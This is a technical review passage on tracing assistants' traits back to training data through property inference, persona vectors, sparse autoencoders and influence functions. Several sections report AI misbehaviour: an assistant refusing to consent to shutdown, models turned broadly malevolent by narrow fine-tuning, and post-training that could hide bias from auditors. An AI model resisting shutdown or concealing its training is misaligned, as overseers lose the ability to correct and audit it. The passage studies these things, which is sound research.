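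For models with documented training data, the share of web text in the samples had a correlation of 0.916 with its share in the corpus, though the estimates could all be too high or too low. Stylistic features such as sentence length and grammatical complexity matched the corpora less well. Liu and colleagues also found that models with more web text in their training data tended to score lower on a test of truthfulness. This is one of the few links between a corpus's overall makeup and something like a trait, but the models also differed in many other ways.

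The number of samples limits what this method can find. If a model's output had exactly the same mix of sources as its corpus, 10,000 samples would be enough to estimate the share of a forum that supplied 2% of the documents to within about 0.3 percentage points. A source that supplied one document in 100,000 would have only a 10% chance of appearing in those samples at all. The method also needs a base model, because post-training changes what a model writes, and an assistant may answer an empty prompt with a greeting.

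The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, provides a different kind of evidence. A common type is built by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text, so the order of the merges records which pairs were most frequent. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues used this order to infer the mix of sources in the text used to build tokenizers.

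Suppose that "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English prose and 4 times in code, while a double space occurs 5 times in prose and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space first, and α is the share of code in the sample, then

40α + 5(1 − α) > 4α + 30(1 − α)

so α is greater than 0.41. Thousands of merges give thousands of such inequalities, which together can narrow the mix considerably. But developers may build a tokenizer from a different mix of text than they use to train the model, or reuse an old tokenizer. And the frequency of letter pairs may distinguish French from Python, but it would hardly distinguish a kind forum from a cruel one.

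### Estimating proportions within a dataset

Researchers have also tried to infer what share of a dataset has some property, such as coming from women or discussing mental illness. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this on ChatDoctor, a collection of conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned models on versions in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. To estimate that share, they prompted the models with openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", had GPT-4o label the patient's gender in thousands of generated samples, and calculated the proportion labelled female.

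The results depended on which part of the conversation the model had learned to predict. When Llama 3 was trained on whole conversations, the estimates were off by only about one percentage point. When it was trained only to predict the doctors' answers, they were off by 24 points at a true share of 30%, and by 6 and 14 points at 50% and 70%. Before fine-tuning, 63% of the patients it wrote about were female, and Huang and colleagues suspect that this tendency still affected its writing. Asking the model directly for the percentage also gave inaccurate answers, which were off by 18 and 16 points at true shares of 30% and 70% even after training on whole conversations.

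Huang and colleagues improved the estimates by fine-tuning at least 35 further models on datasets with known proportions and learning which word frequencies went with which proportion. For models trained only on the answers, words such as "ovaries" in the output helped reveal the share of female patients. Errors for Llama 3 fell to between 7 and 11 points. This method requires knowing the training procedure and the dataset's size, and having similar data to train on. In the answers-only case, errors reached about 20 points when the extra models started from a different base model than the target.

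Estimates for mental and digestive disorders were fairly accurate under both kinds of training, since both patients and doctors mention them. Childbirth was harder to estimate. It came up in 10.6% of the conversations, but the estimates for Llama 3 were off by 5 to 8 percentage points. The original Llama 3 had written about it in only 0.3% of samples, and the researchers think safety training may have discouraged the topic.

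Developers can also use post-training to hide a proportion deliberately. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, took models fine-tuned on the ChatDoctor conversations and trained them to prefer outputs with the under-represented gender. The average error in estimating the gender proportion rose from 3.5 to 17.4 points, worse than the 13 points from always guessing 50%, while the models' medical answers hardly got worse. However, the frequency of "her" still closely tracked the true share of women. If this small amount of preference training can hide a proportion, the much larger amount that commercial assistants receive could easily hide others by accident. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the technique to conceal demographic bias in its training data.

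### Counting names from the weights

With the weights, an investigator can estimate how often particular names appeared in the corpus. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models complete facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". As a model reads the sentence, it represents "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers, s, and later produces another list, o, from which it predicts "trumpet". For some kinds of fact, one simple formula approximates this step for nearly every case:

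o ≈ Ws + b

W and b are the same for every musician. The researchers tested the formula by using it to change s so that the model would name a different instrument.

The formula worked best for facts whose two parts often appeared together in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82 in OLMo, a family of models with open training data. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the formula became reliable once the two parts of a relation's facts had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training.

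Merullo and colleagues then reversed the inference. They fitted a statistical model that used how well the formula worked to predict how often the second item of a fact, such as "trumpet", appeared in the corpus. About 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. When they fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, another open model with a different corpus, 65% of predictions were that close, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. The advantage was smaller when they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, at 49% compared with 41%.

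Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana's name appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus. The method estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

Merullo and colleagues limited the study to facts, partly because facts are easier to count. They mention that models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris". The method might therefore show that a corpus often mentions a fictional AI, but not whether the stories present it as a villain. For an investigator who wants to know why an assistant behaves like that character, the portrayal matters more than the number of mentions.

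### Topics are easier to recover than attitudes

Another method that uses the weights looks for text that could have produced a given change in a model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a base model's weights, θ₀, and those of its fine-tuned version, θ₁. For each document x in a public collection, they calculate g(x), the direction in which training on x would push the weights. They then build up a set of documents whose combined push has a high value of

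Σ g(x) · (θ₁ − θ₀)

which means that it points the same way as the change the fine-tuning actually made.

To test this, they chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had the fine-tuned model label them, and trained a new model on the labeled passages. When the task was sorting news stories by topic, the new model was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% using randomly chosen passages and 88% using the real training data. The method therefore closed almost two-thirds of the gap. When the task was judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data, so the method closed only about a third of the gap. This may be partly because Wikipedia has plenty of text on topics in the news but little open praise or blame.

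The chosen passages were not copies of the original data. In the news experiment, their vocabulary overlapped with it only slightly more than that of random passages did, 85% compared with 82%. Morris and colleagues were looking for data that trains a model about as well as the original, not for the original itself. If the method chose fawning letters for an assistant that flatters people, those letters might be a good substitute for its real training data without having been part of it.

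The method for estimating the share of female patients could in principle also estimate the share of flattering text, if the labels recorded flattery instead of gender. Huang and colleagues suggest a similar extension to the opinions in a news dataset as future work. But for an assistant's traits, the inference would be circular. An investigator who infers from 60% flattering replies that 60% of the training text was flattering has assumed that the habit came from that text, which is what the investigator wanted to find out. A base model avoids some of this problem, though Liu and colleagues' weaker results for style suggest that even its free writing reflects the style of the training text less accurately than the subject.

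These methods are therefore better at recovering sources, topics and proportions than at recovering the attitudes in the text. They might show that a corpus contained a lot of self-help forums, but someone would have to read the forums to learn whether the people there challenged each other or only offered reassurance.

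## Reading traits from a model's internal activations

An investigator with a model's weights can record the model's internal activations as it produces an answer and change them partway through. This can reveal parts of a trait's history that the outputs don't show. For example, the research on sycophancy found that a base model already had components that carry a user's opinion into the answer, and that post-training strengthened them.

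For every token, the model computes a list of numbers called activations. The list has 896 numbers in a very small Qwen model and several thousand in larger models. It passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the numbers in the list instead of replacing them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

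A list of numbers is also a point in space, so the difference between two lists is a direction. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one from a short description of the trait. A program writes opposing instructions, for example one to flatter the user and another to be frank, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge model scores the answers so researchers can discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.

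For each remaining answer x, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the answer's tokens, which gives h(x). The persona vector is the difference between the two group averages:

v = (average h(x) with the trait) − (average h(x) without it)

Both groups answered the same questions, so much of what the answers have in common, such as their topic, cancels out. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

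h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers per token. Averaged over their tokens, two flattering answers give (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two frank ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The group averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, 4). Steering with α = 0.5 would move a frank state of (2, 2) to (3.5, 4), halfway to the flattering average.

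The vector can also measure a trait without changing anything. The projection of a state onto v is

(h · v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, in this case 5. The frank average has a projection of (2×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.8 and the flattering average has one of 7.8. A new state of (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, somewhat closer to the frank end.

Anthropic tested the method on two small open models, mainly for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering produced each trait as expected. The projection onto the "evil" vector tended to rise before the model began an evil answer, so it helped predict such answers. Researchers can use the same projections to score training documents.

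In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two post-trained models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the model already shows it strongly and steering adds little, and steerable if the model shows little of it until steered. Sycophancy was steerable in both models. All nine traits useful to an AI agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural.

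Six of 17 traits relevant to therapy, including empathy, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results counted all six as desirable. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's defaults follow the norms its developers trained it towards. That is plausible, but without a comparison with the base models, it is unclear whether the match comes from post-training or from a corpus that already contained many empathetic therapists.

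The method sometimes fails because the model refuses to write the required examples. When instructed to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so there were no activations from such answers to average. But a vector extracted from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked on the original, so failing to extract a vector is weak evidence that a model has no representation of the trait.

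The method's main limitation for an investigator is having to choose the trait first. Someone who suspects flattery can build a flattery vector, but that vector won't show that the model has also become vindictive.

### Finding what training changed

Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate tool that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large collection of directions, using only a few at a time:

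h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Each direction with its strength is a feature. The features have no preset meanings, so researchers label them afterwards by reading the texts in which they are strongest.

In model diffing, researchers compare a model's internal activity before and after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study why narrow training on bad answers makes a model broadly malevolent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, each set covering a field such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

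Wang and colleagues had trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model, with 64 features active per token. They then looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They recorded the features' activity on 44 test prompts, in the original GPT-4o and in the fine-tuned models.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the models with these features and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening them made the original model misbehave, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better.
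4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", was tenth in the ranking. In pretraining text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a transcript of wartime airmen joking about shooting at mansions. In chat logs, it responds to prompts for the assistant to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

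The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the comparison. It also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although those models still passed the misalignment tests.

Another experiment helps explain why fine-tuning strengthens the feature. When Wang and colleagues increased its activation in the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting the incorrect answers in all the bad-advice datasets, but worse at predicting the answers in almost all the good-advice ones. Strengthening a character that gives bad advice is therefore one way to reduce the error when training on bad advice. The persona selection model would predict this result, which is more direct evidence for that theory than the behaviour alone.

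The texts that activate a feature may not be the ones the model learned it from. A model could form a representation of toxic characters from millions of insults and villains' speeches, and the airmen's transcript could just be a clear example. Removing that transcript from the corpus would probably change nothing. The examples also came from an open collection of web pages, not the corpus used to train the autoencoder, although the strongest examples in OpenAI's corpus were similar.

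Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning had been brief. They also tried ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, so someone reading through the top hundred might still have noticed it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies the approach to open-weight models, as a step towards tracing the behaviour to training data.

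Longer training can change a model too much for one autoencoder to describe both versions well. A crosscoder instead learns a common set of features for two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used crosscoders to compare models from different companies, including a Llama and a Qwen model. But according to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), many features that crosscoders flag as specific to one model are concepts that both models share. An investigator could easily mistake such a feature for an effect of different training.

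### Following four traits through pretraining

Researchers have to look at the base model, or at copies saved during pretraining, to find out when the relevant features first formed. Comparing a finished assistant with a fine-tuned copy doesn't show this.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role. The main differences between the roles were nearly the same in the base version of Gemma 2 27B as in the finished one. But the base model processed answers that the finished model had written rather than playing the roles itself, so the result shows that it distinguishes such characters in text it reads.

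Lu and colleagues also calculated the direction from the average role towards the default Assistant and used it to steer two base models. The models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. The Assistant apparently builds on helpful human characters that base models already represent.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked four traits from near the start of pretraining: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies, or checkpoints, from throughout pretraining. They used 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens, most of them early.

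A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the start of a text about a man called Alex. One version described him as intent on causing harm, and another as guided by strong ethics. Each version then introduced a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the model continued the text. For each trait, they combined 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both.

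They tested each vector on 20 other situations, without describing Alex's character. Activations vary in size a lot during training, so they scaled each push to the model:

h ← h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer, and c sets the size of the push as a fraction of μ. In the two-number example, v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8). If μ were 6 and c were 0.5, steering would add (1.8, 2.4).

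Working vectors appeared after about 0.22% of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would respond to business competitors by producing things nobody else could. When steered with the "evil" vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The vectors could have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent sentences.

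The four traits did not all emerge equally early. The effect of the "evil" vector had levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest this is because evil is simple and common online, while humour requires more skill with language. They did not count examples of either in the corpus, so this explanation remains a guess.

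To test whether any push of the same size would have the same effect, they also steered with random directions and with vectors from examples they had randomly labeled "trait" or "no trait". Neither had much effect on the traits, apart from often lowering sycophancy, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. These controls make the result fairly convincing.

The early vectors also worked on the finished assistant, although later ones generally worked better. This is surprising given how much the vectors changed. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it was only about 0.3 between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining. But 0.3 still indicates a real relationship, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0.

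The content of the traits also changed as pretraining went on. The evil continuations became more sadistic, and the sycophantic ones less often avoided a problem by being indirect.

OLMo-3's developers post-trained it in three stages. It learned first to imitate sample answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to solve tasks with checkable solutions through reinforcement learning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the model with vectors for impoliteness, evil and sycophancy after each stage. The impoliteness vector had less effect after the first stage, perhaps because the sample answers were polite. The effects of the other two dropped only after the second stage, and the third stage made little further difference.

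These figures measure how far steering raises a trait above the model's usual level. They show that preference training made the model harder to steer towards sycophancy, but not how often the unsteered model flatters people.

The researchers repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, the Swiss model whose disclosure earned high grades. The vectors were present at the first checkpoint and generally still steered the finished assistant, but "evil" vectors from before about 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. Overall, post-training weakened steering less than it had in OLMo-3, and the decline in indirect sycophancy did not recur. Apertus's first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through training, so the researchers could not test whether its vectors appear as early as 0.22%.

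The study shows that OLMo-3 could represent these traits long before post-training, but not that an assistant's habit of flattering people comes from pretraining. A model can represent flattery without tending to flatter people itself. Nearly every base model probably has a sycophancy vector, because it has to predict text that contains flattery, so finding one would be little evidence about whether the habit came from pretraining or post-training.

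The study also does not identify the documents that produced the vectors. Thirteen billion tokens are only a small part of the corpus, but one person would still need more than 300 years to read them at the rate assumed earlier. Developers also usually shuffle their corpora, so the first part contains similar kinds of text to the rest.

Marks and colleagues point out another possible bias. Representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates from scratch. If so, researchers would mostly find the ones from pretraining and overestimate how much pretraining shaped the Assistant.

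### Different examples give different vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built "evil" vectors from dialogues and short stories as well as from descriptions of Alex. All three kinds of vector made the model more evil, but the similarity between any two was below 0.5. They also brought out different forms of evil. In OLMo-3, the vector from descriptions produced more attacks in response to wounded pride, while the vector from dialogues produced more harm in the name of a principle and very little sadism.

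Changing the judge model mattered much less. Vectors built with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge had similarities of at least 0.93 with those built using GPT-4.1-mini. If a sycophancy vector built from short stories resembles some part of the corpus, the resemblance may partly reflect the choice of stories. It would be safer to build several vectors from different kinds of text and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

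### Does the model normally use the direction?

Steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but the model may produce that behaviour in some other way when nobody steers it. One reason is that many directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small pushes. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs shift when the activations shift, so that adding v changes the outputs by about Jv. If n is a direction that doesn't affect the outputs, then Jn = 0 and

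J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

In the two-number example, suppose the later layers ignored the second number. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −10) would then steer the model identically, although they point in very different directions. Nobody could tell from the steered answers which vector better represented flattery.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested five traits in two models, comparing each difference-of-averages vector with a vector from another method. The two sentiment vectors for Llama had about the same effect, even though they pointed in largely opposite directions (their similarity was −0.54). This is weaker evidence than the proof, because two vectors will also seem equivalent if neither has much effect.

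A vector can also pick up irrelevant differences between the two groups of answers. If the flattering answers were longer, for example, the vector would partly represent length. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that on many datasets, steering moved almost half the inputs the wrong way, and suggests that irrelevant differences are one cause. Averaging the effect over all inputs can hide these failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the pairs of examples differ in a consistent direction. An investigator can check for this consistency before steering.

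Researchers also disagree about whether an intervention can work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that it can and calls the result an "interpretability illusion", because the edited direction seems to carry information that the model handles elsewhere. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that interpretation.

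Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show more generally that a large effect from changing part of a model's activations does not prove that the model normally uses that part. They copied activations from one film review into the model's processing of another and measured how far its verdict moved. Replacing only the component of the state just before the output that lies along one learned direction moved the verdict about three times as far as replacing the whole state.

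A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up. If the whole has effect T and one part contributes 3T, the rest must contribute about −2T. In normal operation, the two largely cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training method, which had rewarded directions with large effects.

Persona vectors should avoid this problem, because taking the difference between two averages doesn't optimize for a large effect. But researchers often steer very strongly. In the OLMo-3 study, the added vector for three of the four traits was half the typical length of the activations. Wang and colleagues used the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering this strongly may put the model in states it rarely or never reaches with ordinary text.

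The evidence is stronger when the model shows the trait without steering. The toxic persona feature was more active in the misaligned models, and weakening it reduced their misbehaviour. An investigator studying flattery could check whether the sycophancy projection rises before flattering replies in ordinary conversations, and whether subtracting the vector makes those replies more frank. Anthropic found that subtracting a vector can also make a model less capable, so the investigator should check that the replies haven't just become worse. They should also check that subtracting a random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

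## Scoring training documents by their influence on a behaviour

An investigator who has both the weights and the corpus can try to find the documents from which a model learned a behaviour. The surest way would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Doing this for every document would be too expensive, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. The technique comes from statistics in the 1970s, and researchers began using it on neural networks in 2017.

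### Deriving the score

Let L(z, θ) be the model's prediction error on document z when its weights are θ. Training on n documents looks for the weights θ* with the lowest average error. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the score by asking how θ* would move if one document counted slightly more:

θ(ε) minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/n removes the document by cancelling its share of the average.

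The gradient of an error is a list of slopes, one per weight, that shows how the error changes as each weight increases. Let g_z be the gradient for document z, and let H be the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slopes of the average error themselves change as the weights move. At the lowest point, the total slope is zero. When ε changes a little, the weights have to shift so that the slope stays zero:

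H (dθ/dε) + g_z = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g_z

The investigator also needs a query q, which is the text to explain, such as a flattering reply. If g_q is the gradient of the model's error on that reply, then removing z raises this error by about (1/n) g_q · H⁻¹g_z. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, which leaves the influence score:

I(z, q) = g_q · H⁻¹g_z

A document's score is positive if training on it made the model more likely to give the reply, and negative if it made the reply less likely.

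The document gradient g_z shows how strongly the document affects each weight, and the query gradient g_q shows which weights matter for the reply. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the corpus. Where the average error curves steeply, moving a weight would make many other documents harder to predict, so removing one document barely changes that weight.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The query gradient is (1, 2), and the Hessian has 1 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Document A has gradient (2, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 2). Then

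I(A, q) = (1 × 2)/1 + (2 × 0)/8 = 2

I(B, q) = (1 × 0)/1 + (2 × 2)/8 = 0.5

Without the Hessian, the scores would be 2 and 4, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that B had more influence. The reply depends more on the weight that B affects, but changing that weight raises the loss on the other documents eight times as much as an equal change to the other weight.

### Approximating the Hessian

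Even a small language model has around 100 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 10¹⁶ entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways to avoid computing it in full. In all three, they multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. They also scale the gradients to the same magnitude, so that a few documents with huge gradients don't dominate the ranking.

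GradSim, short for gradient similarity, leaves the Hessian out. It is the cheapest method, and it would make the mistake in the example above.

TrackStar estimates a substitute for the Hessian from the compressed gradients. It multiplies pairs of entries within each gradient and averages the products across gradients to find the directions in which gradients are commonly large. The score then gives less weight to similarity in those directions, much as a search engine gives less weight to matches on the word "the".

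K-FAC approximates the Hessian itself, one layer at a time, and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for each token is the product of the layer's input and an error signal at its output. If the two are statistically independent, a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs (A) and one for the error signals (S), can replace the layer's part of the Hessian:

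H_layer ≈ A ⊗ S

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while A and S have a million each. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the error from assuming independence, but requires another pass through the data. EK-FAC made little difference in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests.

### The documents behind a wish not to be shut down

Until 2023, the largest models anyone had used influence functions on were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calculating a gradient for every candidate document takes a lot of compute, so they either processed dozens of queries in one pass or first narrowed the documents down by keyword.

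In one query about self-preservation, a user tells an assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer named Hal, who seems lonely, asks the crew why they can't stay with him. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. A third, from the documents chosen by keyword, was a comic but bleak dialogue between the body parts of someone with a chronic illness. All three are related to the query in theme but share little of its wording.

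The top passages for a model with 810 million parameters were very different. They included one on Anglican bishops in colonial America and one on an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". These passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were otherwise unrelated to it.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that this trend held across the examples the researchers studied. When they translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the same English passages had considerably more influence in the larger models. An investigator who searches a corpus only for text that resembles an assistant's reply could therefore miss much of what shaped the reply. However, Grosse and colleagues found that influence nearly vanished when they reversed the order of key phrases, so even the large models depended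 on wording in some ways.

The Hal passage fits the idea that an assistant takes some of its character from fictional AIs, but it doesn't prove that the story caused the reply. Grosse and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the story. They could search only part of the corpus, so they probably missed more influential passages. The assistant that wrote the reply had also been through post-training, but the scores came from the pretrained model, so any contribution from post-training would not appear in the ranking.

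Most of the influence also came from a small fraction of the documents, but no single passage contributed much. So even the top-ranked passage is more an example of the kind of text that influences the behaviour than its source.

### Removing the answer and checking the method

A list of plausible passages is weak evidence that influence functions work, since people can find a connection between almost any two texts. Sindlinger and colleagues published a stricter test in November 2026. They took a property that a model learns from its corpus, such as a rule of grammar, and proceeded in three steps:

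1. They used a filter to separate the sentences that have the property from the rest of the corpus.
2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another without those sentences, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They checked whether influence functions, applied to the first model, ranked the separated sentences highest for those questions.

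The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The second step confirmed that most of the grammatical knowledge came from the sentences in question. Removing sentences with reflexives such as "himself" from the largest corpus lowered accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50%, the same as guessing. Facts were harder to isolate, as answers went from right to wrong for only 261 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentions often enough to test.

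Each test question pairs a correct sentence, s⁺, with an incorrect one, s⁻, that differs only in the property. To cancel out what the two have in common, the researchers ranked documents by the difference in influence:

I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of the three methods.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Influence functions | Keyword search |
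|---|---|---|---|
| "There is" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | up to 86% | lower |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | about half | about the same |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | about half | lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | up to 35% | lower |

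K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. Keyword search did much better on reflexives, because searching for "himself" finds sentences that contain the word.

Keyword search did poorly on facts partly because the two example sentences differ only in the country, so the ranking depended on "France" against "Germany" and ignored "Paris". It did much better when the researchers ranked documents by the correct sentence alone. They also cite earlier research in which keyword search beat TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact. Since keyword search takes almost no compute, an investigator should run it alongside any influence method.

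Many of the high-ranking sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study which found that removing influential sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so at least some of them contribute.

For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

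A trait such as flattery would probably be harder to trace than any of these properties. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a filter can pick out and that plausibly depend on particular sentences, but no filter can pick out everything that might teach a model to flatter. An investigator also rarely has the incorrect sentence for comparison, and without it the method worked poorly for reflexives and for words that need a negation.

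### Replacing the sentence with a trait

A single reply is a poor query for a trait because most of its words have nothing to do with the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had become malevolent after training on extreme opinions. When a user asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market, and it also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features to group the most influential training examples by topic, and the top groups for ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and food.

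Their alternative replaces the reply's error with the strength of a trait inside the model. Let a(x) be the model's activations at one layer when it processes text x, and let v be the persona vector for the trait. The strength of the trait is

f(x) = v · a(x)

The derivation is otherwise the same. If document z counts slightly more, the weights move in the direction −H⁻¹g_z, so f changes at the rate

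I_v(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹g_z

where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the weights. The minus sign is there because a document that teaches a trait raises f, whereas a document that supports a reply lowers the error on it. A positive score again means that the document contributed. For the revenge example, the top groups now included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

This is called Concept Influence, and it costs as much to compute as the original. Kowal and colleagues show that two much cheaper methods are rough approximations of it. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the activations for text x shift when the weights shift, and let d be the gradient of the document's error with respect to the activations instead of the weights. By the chain rule, ∇f = J(x)ᵀv and g_z = J(z)ᵀd. Leaving out the Hessian, as GradSim does, gives

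I_v(z) ≈ −v · J(x)J(z)ᵀd

The next step replaces J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −v · d. This drastic simplification assumes that a change in how the model processes the document carries over directly to the query.

Finally, −d is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the document easier to predict. For a training example with a prompt and a response, that is roughly from the model's own answer towards the response in the data. The result is the projection difference:

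v · [a(prompt, training response) − a(prompt, model's own answer)]

Generating an answer to every prompt takes time. Dropping that term leaves the vector filter, which simply measures how strongly the training response expresses the trait:

v · a(prompt, training response)

The vector filter and the projection difference can rank training responses differently. The flattery vector from the earlier example, (3, 4), has length 5. For one prompt, the training response has activations (5, 6) and the model's own answer has (4, 5), so their projections onto the vector are 7.8 and 6.4. For a second prompt, the activations are (4, 3) and (2, 2), and the projections are 4.8 and 2.8. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher because it is more flattering. The projection difference ranks the second higher, at 2.0 against 1.4, because the model's own answer to the first prompt was already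 almost as flattering as the training response.

### Filtering by the scores

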